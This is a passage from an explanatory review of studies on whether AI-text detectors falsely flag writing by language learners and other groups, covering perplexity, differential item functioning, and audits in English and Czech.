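Matching texts by how many detectors flag them requires no information about origin, so researchers can do it when they are unsure who wrote the texts, but it can reveal only how one detector differs from the rest. Suppose five detectors all behave like Detector A and make their errors independently on texts of equal predictability. Each flags 14.6% of learners' texts and 5.6% of native speakers'. Among texts that exactly two of the five have flagged, the chance that any particular detector is one of those two is two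 in five, for learners and native speakers alike. The same reasoning applies to every other total, so the matched odds ratio is 1 for all five detectors. It doesn't reveal the bias they share because that bias also affects the totals used for matching.

The problem is worse if one detector in the set is fair. Suppose four detectors each flag 30% of learners' human texts and 10% of native speakers', a fifth flags 10% of both, and the verdicts are independent. Among texts with exactly one flag, the fair detector raised that flag on 20% of the native speakers' texts but only 6% of the learners'. Its matched odds ratio is 0.26, which would count as a large effect on the ETS scale. Each biased detector raised the flag on 23% of the learners' texts and 20% of the native speakers'. That gives an odds ratio of 1.23, which counts as negligible, although the true odds ratio is 3.86. A researcher who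 matched texts on total score would therefore discard the only fair detector.

Zeinfeld and colleagues leave the question under study out of the total, so that it can't affect the variable used for matching. Doing the same with detectors removes the arithmetic guarantee in the example with five identical detectors, but the problem remains when many detectors respond to the same trait, such as predictability. The number of other detectors that flag a text is then a good indicator of how predictable the text is, so matching on that number amounts to matching on predictability.

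Leaving the studied question out of the total also has a drawback, because Holland and Thayer showed that the Mantel-Haenszel test works exactly if the total includes that question and the Rasch model holds. In that model, questions differ in difficulty but are equally good at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, concluded that the result does not extend to a much broader class of questions. Detectors are unlikely to satisfy the Rasch model, since some separate human from machine texts far better than others.

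Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies relying only on observed measures cannot, in general, establish either bias or its absence. This is a serious obstacle for exams because ability is never observed. Researchers testing detectors can avoid the problem by using texts of known origin, such as essays written under supervision or before chatbots existed. If people wrote every text, any flag is an error, so false positive rates reveal a bias even when all the detectors share it.

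### What the detectors have in common

Two recent studies used item response theory, a family of statistical models for exams, to analyse many detectors together. They reversed the roles above, treating the texts as questions and the detectors as test-takers. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, ran 14 detectors on 16,000 human and 16,000 machine texts. With a single ability, their model would be:

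P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the detector's ability, β is the text's difficulty, and α (unrelated to the odds ratio above) is how sharply the text separates able detectors from weak ones. If θ equals β, the detector has a 50% chance of being right. Zhao and colleagues modeled each detector as having five abilities instead of one, because detectors may succeed on different texts for different reasons.

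All 14 detectors had their highest value on the same ability, but the details suggest that it isn't purely the ability to detect machine origin. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC (0.74) but the lowest value on the shared ability. That ability also correlated strongly (0.87) with F1, which can reward a detector for flagging nearly everything. In a collection that is half machine text, a program that flags every text has an F1 of 0.67, and the best detector in this study had only 0.70. The shared ability may therefore partly reflect how readily a detector flags texts. It could also partly reflect sensitivity to predictability, because 11 of the 14 detectors compute their scores from a language model's probabilities.

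The detectors in this study were weak, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.74, and did not include the leading commercial ones. Zhao and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold on the same texts they then analysed. They aimed to compare benchmark texts and detectors, and did not divide the writers into groups. *FIBER* (2026) uses a similar model for another purpose, to improve detection by combining Fast-DetectGPT with a record of which texts various detectors got right.

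### Studies that come close to a DIF analysis

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a full differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of AI-text detectors. Such an analysis would use texts known to be human-written, match groups of writers on a stated variable, test for both uniform and non-uniform differences between the groups, and report effect sizes for each detector. In 2018, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart to DIF in machine-learning research on fairness.

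Several studies have done parts of such a test. *Who Writes What* (2025) used conventional tests of differences between averages to compare detector results by writers' sex and level of English. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, used regression to check 16 detectors for bias on student essays, a method closer to differential item functioning (DIF) analysis. Others have used DIF analysis itself on related problems. Zeinfeld and colleagues applied it to chatbots taking exams, and the software package *aiDIF* compares AI and human grading of essays. According to the package's documentation, its measure of AI bias can be zero even when both kinds of grading show large DIF, because the AI may have reproduced the human graders' bias. Comparing detectors that share a bias can miss that bias for the same reason.

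The most accurate detectors are hard to analyze fully because they produce too few false positives to compare. If a detector flags none of 300 learners' texts, its true false positive rate for learners could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and the researcher cannot usefully estimate the Mantel-Haenszel ratio. The researcher would need thousands of texts from each group, or would have to compare the detector's scores instead, if the vendor reports them in enough detail.

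## Learner writing and the perplexity explanation

Complaints about biased detectors most often concern learners of English, and the usual explanation is that their writing has low perplexity, meaning a language model can predict its words easily. Writers with small vocabularies use common words, which are easier to predict, so a detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of machine origin flags their work. This explanation could be wrong, because learners' prose may not be more predictable, a detector may not rely on predictability, or a gap between groups may have another cause. Three studies from 2023 to 2026 disagree about which parts of this explanation are correct.

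### The finding from 2023

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (March 2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an exam of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

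Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. This supports the perplexity explanation better than the gap itself does, because it compares learners with other learners who did a similar task. But it applies mainly to the detectors of that time. Most of the seven were built on GPT-2, and Liang and colleagues also measured perplexity with a version of GPT-2, so their measurements were likely to agree with the detectors' results.

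The finding still matters in misconduct disputes. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an article from a British higher education think tank, cites it while discussing a complaint that the student ombudsman for England and Wales partly upheld. The university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native and 3.2% for native writers across six studies. It concludes that non-native students are about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. The ratio compares false flags, not accusations, and may not hold for other detectors or longer texts.

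### Age, task, source and length

The two sets of essays differed in more than their writers' first language. The American essays were written by eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old, while many people take the TOEFL to apply to a university. The essays also answered different questions. The American ones came from a competition in automated grading, and the TOEFL ones from a forum whose users may have posted their more polished work. If so, the American essays probably contained more mistakes, and spelling mistakes make a text harder to predict.

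The TOEFL essays were also unusually short. *Ghostbuster* (2023), which presents another detector, gives their median length as 104 words, compared with 315 in TOEFL11, a large collection of essays by people who took the real exam. The detectors it tested were generally over 95% accurate on learner writing but did much worse on these 91 essays. Ghostbuster's F1 on them was 74.7. On unfamiliar kinds of text of about 100 words, its F1 ranged from 75.6 to 93.1, so the essays' short length probably explains most of the drop, but not all.

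Turnitin made the same objection to the study. In *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, Adamson tested the company's detector on up to 2,000 texts by learners and up to 2,000 by native speakers in each of two length bands. Among texts of at least 300 words, both groups had a false positive rate slightly above 1%, with no significant difference. At those sample sizes and rates, a difference must exceed roughly 0.6 percentage points to be significant. The test therefore rules out a gap like the one from 2023, but the true rates could still be 1% for native speakers and 1.5% for learners.

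Among texts of 150 to 300 words, Adamson found higher rates and a larger gap between learners and native speakers. The larger gap suggests that a detector with little text gives more weight to something that differs between the two groups. If short texts were simply harder to classify, both groups' rates might have risen by the same amount.

Ardito (2023) reviewed the dispute at the end of 2023 in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* and knew of no evidence beyond the Stanford study and Turnitin's reply. Ardito, a mathematics lecturer, opposes the use of detectors but concluded that this evidence was not enough to establish a bias, although a bias would be unsurprising in a detector based on perplexity.

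### What rewording the essays shows

Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword the essays and ran the detectors again. They did the same with admissions essays and scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had written. The first two rows of the table show averages over the seven detectors, and the last two show the highest rate for any single detector.

| Original texts | Instruction to ChatGPT | Flagged before | Flagged after |
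| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 TOEFL essays by people | Choose words more like a native speaker's | 61% | 12% |
| 88 American essays by people | Simplify words, as if by a non-native speaker | 5% | 57% |
| 31 admissions essays by ChatGPT | Use literary language | 100% | 13% |
| 145 scientific abstracts by ChatGPT | Use advanced technical language | 68% | 28% |

Perplexity rose wherever the flag rate fell. In the American essays, perplexity fell and the flag rate rose. But the four results are not equally strong evidence, because ChatGPT chose the new words in every case.

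The result for the American essays is the weakest because the rewording made them partly machine-written, so some of the new flags may have been correct. A control in which ChatGPT reworded the same essays without simplifying them would have shown how much of the rise came from ChatGPT's involvement alone.

The same flaw makes the TOEFL result more striking, because the detectors flagged far fewer essays after a machine had helped to write them. Recognition of machine involvement can't explain that drop. The admissions essays and abstracts are the clearest cases, since most of their flags disappeared even though ChatGPT wrote them entirely, both before and after the change.

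These experiments show that wording strongly affected the detectors' verdicts, but not that vocabulary caused the original gap. An instruction to improve word choice may also lead ChatGPT to correct grammar, restructure sentences or lengthen the essay, and any of these could change a score. The detectors also flagged the reworded TOEFL essays at more than twice the rate of the original American essays.

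### Whether learners write more predictable English

Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in professional writing by measuring the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after adjusting for reviewers' ratings (p = 0.033). This is weak support because the tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.07. An author's country is also only a rough guide to their first language.

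Tang and van Hell (2024) present stronger evidence in *Learning to Write Rationally*. They used GPT-2 to measure the surprisal of words in 11,000 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of 11 first languages, and in 400 essays by native speakers from another collection. The learners' words were less surprising than the native speakers', and the estimated gap was more than twice as large for the lowest-scoring learners as for the highest-scoring ones (3.97 against 1.70).

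The native speakers' essays came from a separate collection with its own tasks, so part of the gap between learners and native speakers may come from differences between the collections rather than from language. Such differences are less likely to explain the trend among the learners, who all took the same exam. Average surprisal also varied with the learners' first language, even at similar levels of proficiency. A result for Chinese writers, like the one from 2023, may therefore not apply to Spanish or Arabic speakers.

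Tang and van Hell also measured entropy, or expected surprisal. It was higher in learners' essays than in native speakers' essays, even though the learners' actual words were less surprising. Detectors that correct for a baseline, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, could therefore widen the gap between learners and native speakers, although the same correction helps with differences in genre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a native speaker's essay has an expected surprisal of 3.0 and an actual surprisal of 3.3, while a learner's has 3.2 and 3.0. The learner's actual surprisal is 9% lower, but the learner's ratio of actual to expected surprisal is 15% lower (0.94 compared with 1.10).

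The size of any such effect depends on the scoring models, and it may be too small to get learners' writing flagged. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from EssayForum, a website where learners get help with academic writing, and it correctly classified 99.67% of them. Accuracy was the same when the essays' grammar was corrected, and the scores before and after correction largely overlapped. The test included no essays by native speakers, so it can't show whether learners' scores lie closer to the threshold than native speakers' scores do.

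### Detectors trained on exam essays

In 2024, Yang Jiang and three colleagues at ETS, which produces the TOEFL, trained detectors that use perplexity. They used 10,000 essays by people who had taken the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and 10,000 essays that ChatGPT wrote for the same 50 writing tasks. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) reports that the study's best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays kept out of training, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

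Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, was one kind of input, and the rest came from e-rater, ETS's automated essay grader. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists some of e-rater's measurements: errors in grammar, usage, punctuation and style, the number and length of the essay's parts, and average word length. It describes the language of machine-written essays as almost impeccable.

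A classifier could use perplexity without flagging learners if it also counted errors. Suppose that in a logistic regression, predictable wording adds 3 to the score and each error per 100 words subtracts 1. A ChatGPT essay with predictable wording and no errors scores 3, which gives a 95% probability of machine origin. A learner's equally predictable essay with five errors per 100 words scores −2, which gives 12%. A detector that used only perplexity would treat the two essays alike. But counting errors would not protect a learner who corrected every mistake or had a tutor do it.

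Errors are probably not the whole explanation. Zu and colleagues tested detectors on essays from an English proficiency test, whose takers are presumably mostly learners, and added typing errors to an average of 3.5% of the words in the machine essays. Detectors based on e-rater and perplexity still flagged only 1.4% to 4.1% of 1,000 human essays, and fine-tuned RoBERTa models flagged 0.1% to 0.9%. Random typing errors differ from a learner's missing articles, so the detectors may still have used some errors to tell the essays apart. Zu and colleagues did not compare groups of writers.

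The training data may matter more. The ETS detectors were trained on thousands of test-takers' essays, labelled as human and written in answer to the same questions that were later used to test the detectors. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that exams make detection easier because the questions are fixed, the time is limited and invigilators watch the writers. A university that checks coursework has none of these advantages. The GRE result shows that, under these conditions, a detector can use perplexity without a visible bias against learners. It doesn't show that the commercial detectors from 2023 were fair, because Jiang and colleagues tested detectors they had built themselves.

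Pangram's early results also suggest that training data affects how often detectors flag learners' writing. Emi and Spero kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of training and report that the detector flagged none of them, which they attribute to the composition of their training set. An updated version of GPTZero flagged 7.7%. Zero flags among 91 essays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by learners in grades 8 to 12 and 0.09% of 5,600 by undergraduates at Asian universities. These are the vendor's own figures, with no matching native speakers for comparison. Still, if learners' false positive rate is about 0.1%, it can't be much higher than anyone else's.

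### Vocabulary and errors in Czech

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found the opposite difference in predictability. They took 450 essays by learners who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 essays of similar length by native pupils in primary and secondary schools. They then computed average surprisal with a small Llama model, using the first 50 tokens of each text only as context. (They call this quantity entropy, but it is the logarithm of perplexity, not the expected surprisal that Tang and van Hell measured.)

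The learners' essays were harder to predict than the native pupils' essays, averaging 3.48 against 3.19. With the same method, the English essays from 2023 still showed the original pattern, in which the TOEFL essays were easier to predict (2.50) than the American ones (2.99).

Al Ali and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary lowers surprisal because the writer relies on common words, while errors raise it. A language model often splits a word into several tokens. Once it has the first part of "accordion", the rest is easy to predict, so a correctly spelled word usually has only one improbable token. If the writer types "accordoin", the later tokens are improbable too, and each raises the average surprisal. Czech nouns, adjectives and verbs take many endings, which gives learners more chances to make errors than English does.

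Proficiency has opposite effects on surprisal in the two languages, as this account predicts. In Czech, 29 essays by advanced learners averaged 2.97, compared with 3.48 for the main group, presumably because they contained fewer errors. In English, Tang and van Hell found that surprisal rises with proficiency, so vocabulary seems to matter more than errors there.

The explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Al Ali and colleagues based the part about errors on a close look at selected essays. A direct test would be to correct the errors without changing the vocabulary, then measure the same essays again. The native writers were also schoolchildren, some only in fifth grade, so age could still affect the comparison, as it could in the 2023 comparison.

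### A perplexity cut-off applied to Czech texts

The averages and standard deviations that Al Ali and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how a detector based only on average surprisal would treat different kinds of Czech writing. Their machine-written training texts average 2.14 and the matching human texts 3.30. The midpoint, 2.72, is a natural cut-off, with any text below it counting as machine-written. If the values in each group follow a normal distribution, the share below the cut-off is

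share flagged = Φ((2.72 − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the learners' essays, (2.72 − 3.48) / 0.57 is −1.33, and about 9% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

| Czech texts | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o texts modelled on the corpus | 2.14 | 0.29 | 98% |
| Human texts from the corpus (press, non-fiction, fiction) | 3.30 | 0.27 | 1.6% |
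| Learners' essays | 3.48 | 0.57 | 9% |
| Native pupils' essays | 3.19 | 0.49 | 17% |
| Human online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–21 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Human Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 86% |

On the texts used to set the cut-off, this detector catches 98% of the machine texts and flags 1.6% of the human ones. It would flag native pupils almost twice as often as learners, the reverse of the bias people usually expect. Yet it would also flag learners more often than the corpus texts, even though the learners' average score is further from the machine texts. The learners' essays vary more, so more of them fall below the cut-off. Comparing group averages can therefore give the wrong idea of who faces more false positives.

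For a cut-off like this one, register (here, essay or abstract) matters much more than the writer's first language. The cut-off would flag about 85% of the thesis abstracts, which students wrote before ChatGPT existed. The flag rates for learners and native pupils differ by eight percentage points, compared with more than 80 for the abstracts and the corpus.

### Three detectors and a stray character

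Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which classifies a text by the words it contains, and fine-tuned RobeCzech, a Czech model based on RoBERTa. They also ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on up to 100 texts of each kind. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Texts | Naive Bayes | RobeCzech | RobeCzech, trained with noise | Plagramme |
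| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learners' essays | 8.7% | 47.6% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Native pupils' essays | 6.2% | 28.4% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
| Advanced learners' essays (29) | 24.1% | 89.7% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Native pupils' essays, ages 16–18 (29) | 24.1% | 62.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–21 | 80.2% | 66.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| Human Wikipedia articles | 9.4% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

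The first version of RobeCzech appeared seriously biased because it flagged learners' essays 19 percentage points more often than native pupils' essays. The cause was the non-breaking space, a character that looks like an ordinary space but prevents a line break. It occurred in the native pupils' files but in none of the other collections, including the training data. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the false positive rate for native pupils rose from 28% to 58%, above the learners' 48%. They suspect that the classifier had learned to treat rare tokens in general as a sign of human writing.

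Unlike the line breaks in scientific abstracts, which classifiers learned from their training data, the non-breaking space was not in the training data, so cleaning that data would not have helped. The researchers instead retrained RobeCzech on texts with random characters and irregular spacing added. The new version flagged native pupils slightly more often than learners (p < 0.03). Among the advanced writers the difference went the other way, but it was not significant with 29 essays in each group.

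Al Ali and colleagues conclude that none of the detectors was systematically biased against learners of Czech. The results support this, but they don't rule out a modest bias. RobeCzech misclassified too many human essays to be usable in a school, whatever the gap between groups. Plagramme misclassified only two of 100 learners' essays and one of 100 native pupils' essays, but with samples this small, learners' true rate could be about four percentage points higher than native pupils' rate.

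### Testing the link to perplexity

To test whether these detectors rely on predictability, Al Ali and colleagues correlated their scores with average surprisal separately for human and machine texts, because pooling the two could produce a strong correlation even for a detector that responds only to origin. Within each class, the average correlations were negative, as the perplexity explanation predicts, but no stronger than -0.2. At that strength, surprisal accounts for at most 4% of the variation in scores. The correlations were stronger for text from a Llama model, which the detectors were worse at catching.

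A weak correlation can understate a detector's reliance on predictability if the detector scores nearly every human text close to zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the false positive rates also suggest that the reliance is weak. Human Wikipedia articles and thesis abstracts have almost the same average surprisal (2.40 and 2.34), yet naive Bayes flagged 9% of the articles and 80% of the abstracts. The first version of RobeCzech flagged 15% and 66%. These classifiers must be responding to some other difference between the two, perhaps the vocabulary of academic summaries.

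The most informative result for English comes from a side experiment in which Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the essays from 2023. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays (21 of 91) and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is lower than the 2023 average of 61% and the best detector's 48% that year, but it is still 23 percentage points above the American rate. We also can't tell from one newer detector how much detectors in general have improved.

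Perplexity seems to explain almost none of the gap between the two groups. The TOEFL essays are more predictable on average, so comparing only the two groups would have appeared to confirm the 2023 explanation. But if Plagramme flagged these essays because their wording was predictable, it should also have given higher scores to the more predictable essays within each group. The correlation between perplexity and score would then have been negative, but it was between 0 and 0.04. Matching the essays on predictability, as in a DIF analysis, would therefore probably leave most of the gap in place.

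The cause of the remaining 23-point gap is unknown. Plagramme may respond to the stock phrases of exam answers, to a narrow range of sentence structures or to the shortness of the texts. The two sets of essays still differ in age, task and source, so this gap does not measure the effect of first language any better than the original 56-point gap did. Making Plagramme ignore predictable wording would probably not close the gap.

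## False flags by language status, race, gender and dialect

The 2023 study of TOEFL essays compared 179 essays whose writers differed in age and task as well as first language. Later audits use thousands of texts with recorded facts about the writers, so they can also cover race, gender, income and dialect. Many detectors flag learners of English more often than other writers, but the size of the gap varies greatly. For most other attributes, which group is flagged more often also varies.

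### Sixteen detectors on US school essays

Stowe and colleagues combined three collections of persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Of the 41,743 essays, 10,664 are by English-language learners. The researchers ran 16 publicly available detectors on them, with thresholds that made false positives and misses about equally common on 1,000 benchmark texts. For each detector they then fitted a logistic regression, in essence:

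log odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁ learner + β₂ race + β₃ gender + β₄ income + β₅ perplexity + β₆ length

Students wrote all the essays, so every flag is an error. Each group coefficient shows how the odds of a false flag differ between two groups when the other five quantities are equal. With 16 detectors and four attributes, there are 64 such coefficients.

Tiny differences can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so Stowe and colleagues also used dominance analysis. This method measures how much each predictor improves the regression's fit, averaged over combinations of the other predictors, as a share of the total. They counted an effect as meaningful if it was significant (p < 0.00016) and had a share above 5%, and only 12 of the 64 effects qualified.

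| Attribute | Meaningful effects | Group flagged more often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English-learner status | 4 | Learners, by all four detectors |
| Economic status | 5 | Better-off students by three, disadvantaged students by two |
| Race (White or non-White) | 2 | White students by one, non-White students by one |
| Gender | 1 | Female students |

Learner status is the only attribute with several effects in the same direction. Judged by statistical significance alone, ten detectors were more likely to flag learners and two were less likely. The three detectors that flagged better-off students more often are all versions of BiScope trained on different data.

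Half of the 12 effects come from detectors that did worse than guessing on a benchmark of similar student essays. None comes from the four most accurate detectors, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Stowe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.49 between a detector's AUROC and how well the regression predicted its errors, and they suggest that better detectors may be less biased. With 16 detectors, that correlation is not quite significant (p ≈ 0.06). The regression also includes perplexity and length, so it could predict a detector's errors well even if the detector were not biased against any group.

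The 5% rule measures relative importance, not the size of a gap, so a small gap can have a large share if nothing else predicts the detector's errors. On the ETS scale for exam questions, six of the 64 coefficients are at least moderate if each attribute is coded 0 or 1, but only one of them is among the 12 that meet the 5% rule. That coefficient is for Ghostbuster, where learners had 2.6 times the odds of a false flag, a large effect on the ETS scale.

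The learners' essays also come partly from a different source. At least 44% of them must come from the one collection that contains only learners, because the other two collections don't have enough learners' essays. The regression doesn't include the collection as a variable, so if the essays in that collection differ in formatting or topic, the difference would look like an effect of learner status.

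### What holding perplexity constant hides

In a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, perplexity and length would be the matching variables, and a non-zero group coefficient would indicate uniform DIF. The regression doesn't test for non-uniform DIF because it has no term for a gap that changes size or direction with perplexity.

Because the study matches on perplexity, it tests whether a gap remains after taking predictability into account. It can't detect bias that works through predictable wording, such as that of the hypothetical Detector A. It therefore can't rule out what people most often allege, that detectors flag learners because their English is predictable.

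Matching can also reveal a gap that students wouldn't experience. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 detectors, gave learners and other students average scores that differed by only 0.001, but after adjustment, learners had 1.3 times the odds of a false flag. One version of BiScope gave learners slightly higher average scores, but after adjustment it was less likely to flag them than other students. Spelling and grammar errors might explain results like Desklib's. If errors make learners' essays harder to predict, as they did in Czech, they may offset some other feature that raises the score. Comparing only equally predictable essays would remove that offset.

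The unadjusted averages are closer to what students face. Of the 16 detectors, 12 gave learners a higher average score, but the difference exceeded 0.05 for only three: Ghostbuster (0.14), the compression-based detector ZipPy (0.14) and a version of DeTeCtive (0.18). The last two were among the detectors that did worse than guessing. These averages don't account for race or income, though. A second regression without perplexity would show the whole learner gap among otherwise similar students, including any part due to predictable wording.

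### Race and combinations of attributes

In the regression, race and gender appeared to matter little. Stowe and colleagues revised this conclusion after dividing the essays into 16 subgroups, one for each combination of the four attributes, and comparing each subgroup with all the other essays. They report that seven detectors flagged non-White learners more often, three of them only when the students were male. Only one detector flagged White learners more often.

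Sample size could account for much of the contrast between White and non-White learners. There were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, with each set divided into four subgroups by gender and income. If a detector flags half of all essays, a gap would have to be about 4 percentage points to reach the study's significance level in a typical subgroup of non-White learners, and about 12 points in a typical subgroup of White learners. Several of the gaps for non-White learners were between 3 and 8 points, and the test would probably have missed gaps of that size among White learners. The detector that flagged both groups more often had a gap of 10 points for one subgroup of White learners and 15 to 16 points for non-White learners. Adding the product of race and learner status to the regression would directly test whether the learner gap differs by race.

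The category "non-White" also combines groups that detectors flag at different rates. Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag those by Black students. ZipPy's difference from the rest of the essays was +0.10 for Asian and Pacific Islander students and −0.07 for Black students, so the two partly cancel out when White and non-White students are compared. The detector E5 showed the reverse pattern, at −0.09 and +0.08. These comparisons don't adjust for learner status, income or perplexity.

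Some of the reported differences also conflict in direction. For E5, White students have a higher average score than non-White students in the two-group comparison, but a lower score than everyone else in the six-group comparison. Binoculars appears to flag disadvantaged students more in the overall averages but less in the subgroup results. Binoculars gives machine text low scores, so one of the analyses may not have reversed the sign. This also affects the count of seven detectors, which includes Binoculars even though its listed difference for non-White learners is negative. The direction of the smaller effects is therefore uncertain.

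### Bias in human judgments

Stowe and colleagues also gave a mixture of student essays and continuations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to three annotators who work in deepfake detection. The annotators were 45%, 49% and 53% accurate, about the same as guessing, and none showed a significant bias on any of the four attributes. This is weak evidence that people are fairer than detectors, because each annotator judged only 231 to 318 texts, about half of them human-written, and a gap between two groups would have to be roughly 20 percentage points to be significant. The largest gap was 18 points, for an annotator who was more likely to suspect better-off students of using AI.

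In a larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), participants did suspect male freelancers more often than female freelancers of using AI in their writing (p = 0.037). The gap grew when the researchers made the writing style more typical of AI. When participants strongly suspected AI use, their stated likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from between 70 and 80 on a 100-point scale to about 40, whether the freelancer was a man or a woman.

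### Accuracy can hide false positives

*Who Writes What*, by Li and Wan, uses essays from a corpus of Asian learners of English. The 2,569 writers, 73 of them native speakers, each wrote one essay on banning smoking in restaurants and one on part-time jobs. The shared topics avoid the difference in tasks that weakened the 2023 study. Li and Wan then had 12 language models write essays on the same topics while imitating writers with the same gender, field of study, level of English and language background.

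One study tested ten detectors and compared their accuracy between groups, adjusting each attribute for the others. Level of English significantly affected the accuracy of all ten, and language environment (native, second or foreign language) affected nine. Field of study had a significant effect on five and gender on none. Without adjustment, gender was significant for nine detectors, but the largest difference in accuracy was about one percentage point.

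These results are weak evidence about false accusations, because the comparison pools 5,138 human essays with 61,656 machine ones. Each group's accuracy therefore depends 12 times as much on catching machine essays as on recognizing human ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine essays in two groups, but wrongly flags 5% of human essays in one group and 30% in the other. Its accuracy would be 90.4% and 88.5%, a gap of about two percentage points, even though the false positive rates differ by 25 points.

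Seven of the ten detectors were least accurate for native speakers. Binoculars' adjusted accuracy was 95% for learners at the lowest level and 90% for native speakers. False positives alone could produce this gap only if Binoculars' false positive rate were 65 percentage points higher for native speakers than for those learners. More likely, it missed more of the machine-written essays that imitated native speakers, which would not be a bias against human writers.

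The analysis also can't separate the effects of proficiency and language environment for the 73 native speakers, because they form their own category in both variables.

### Dialect, slang and short messages

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more kinds of writing. Its benchmark contains 208,166 pairs of human texts and AI rewrites, grouped by demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. The researchers ran four open detectors at default thresholds and reported precision, recall and F1. Recall on human texts is the share that the detector labels as human, so the false positive rate is 100% minus recall.

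The table shows these rates for three of the detectors. It omits RADAR because the precision and recall reported for it on the dialect texts cannot both be correct if there are equal numbers of human and machine texts.

| Human texts | Flagged by Desklib | Flagged by E5 | Flagged by ZipPy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays by White students | 14% | 79% | 83% |
| Essays by Black students | 13% | 71% | 79% |
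| Essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students | 18% | 81% | 85% |
| Short texts in African American English | 80% | 29% | 2% |
| Short texts in Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 2% |
| Short texts in Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 1% |

Desklib and E5 flagged African American English more often than Standard American English, by 15 and 26 percentage points. These gaps may reflect dialect bias, but the texts come from separate collections, so topic or text length could account for part of the difference. The texts are also mostly social-media posts and phone messages, which are far shorter than the minimum length many detectors require.

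The kind of text affects how often a detector flags it more than the dialect does. Desklib flagged 14% of White students' essays and 65% of short texts in Standard American English, while ZipPy flagged 83% of the essays and 1% of the short texts. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses alongside a sample of AI writing, and a short text contains little repetition for it to compress. An audit that compared essays by one group with short messages by another could find a large bias in either direction, depending on the detector.

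The comparison of slang with standard English has similar problems. In the results for human texts, Desklib flagged 88% of sentences in Gen Z slang and 59% of their standard equivalents. But the precision Basu and colleagues report for the matching machine texts implies that Desklib flagged nearly all the standard sentences too. Even if the first figures are right, they come from isolated sentences, so they are weak evidence about informal writing of ordinary length.

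Desklib flagged 23% of school essays by English learners and 15% of those by other students, but its rates for male and female students differed by only one percentage point. It flagged 35% of the 184 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students, 21 points more than for White students. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

These results for learners seem to contradict those of Stowe and colleagues, who found almost no difference in Desklib's average scores for learners and other students. Both studies used essays from the same collection, but Stowe and colleagues used more data and set their own threshold. The studies may also have used different versions of Desklib, and groups with similar average scores can still have different false positive rates.

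### Why the direction changes between detectors

Groups of writers differ in several ways at once, and detectors weigh these differences differently. A language learner may use common words but also make spelling errors. A detector that relies mainly on vocabulary could flag learners more often, while one that treats errors as a sign of human writing could flag them less. A well-taught native speaker may write long, formal sentences that one detector associates with AI assistants and another does not.

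False flags also depend on how a detector corrects for predictability. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) measured how often a random formal human text looked more machine-like than a random informal one. A value of 0.5 means that neither kind of text tended to look more machine-like.

| Score | Chance that the formal text looks more machine-like |
| --- | --- |
| Average log-rank | 0.91 |
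| Share of words ranked first by the model (GLTR) | 0.87 |
| Average surprisal | 0.68 |
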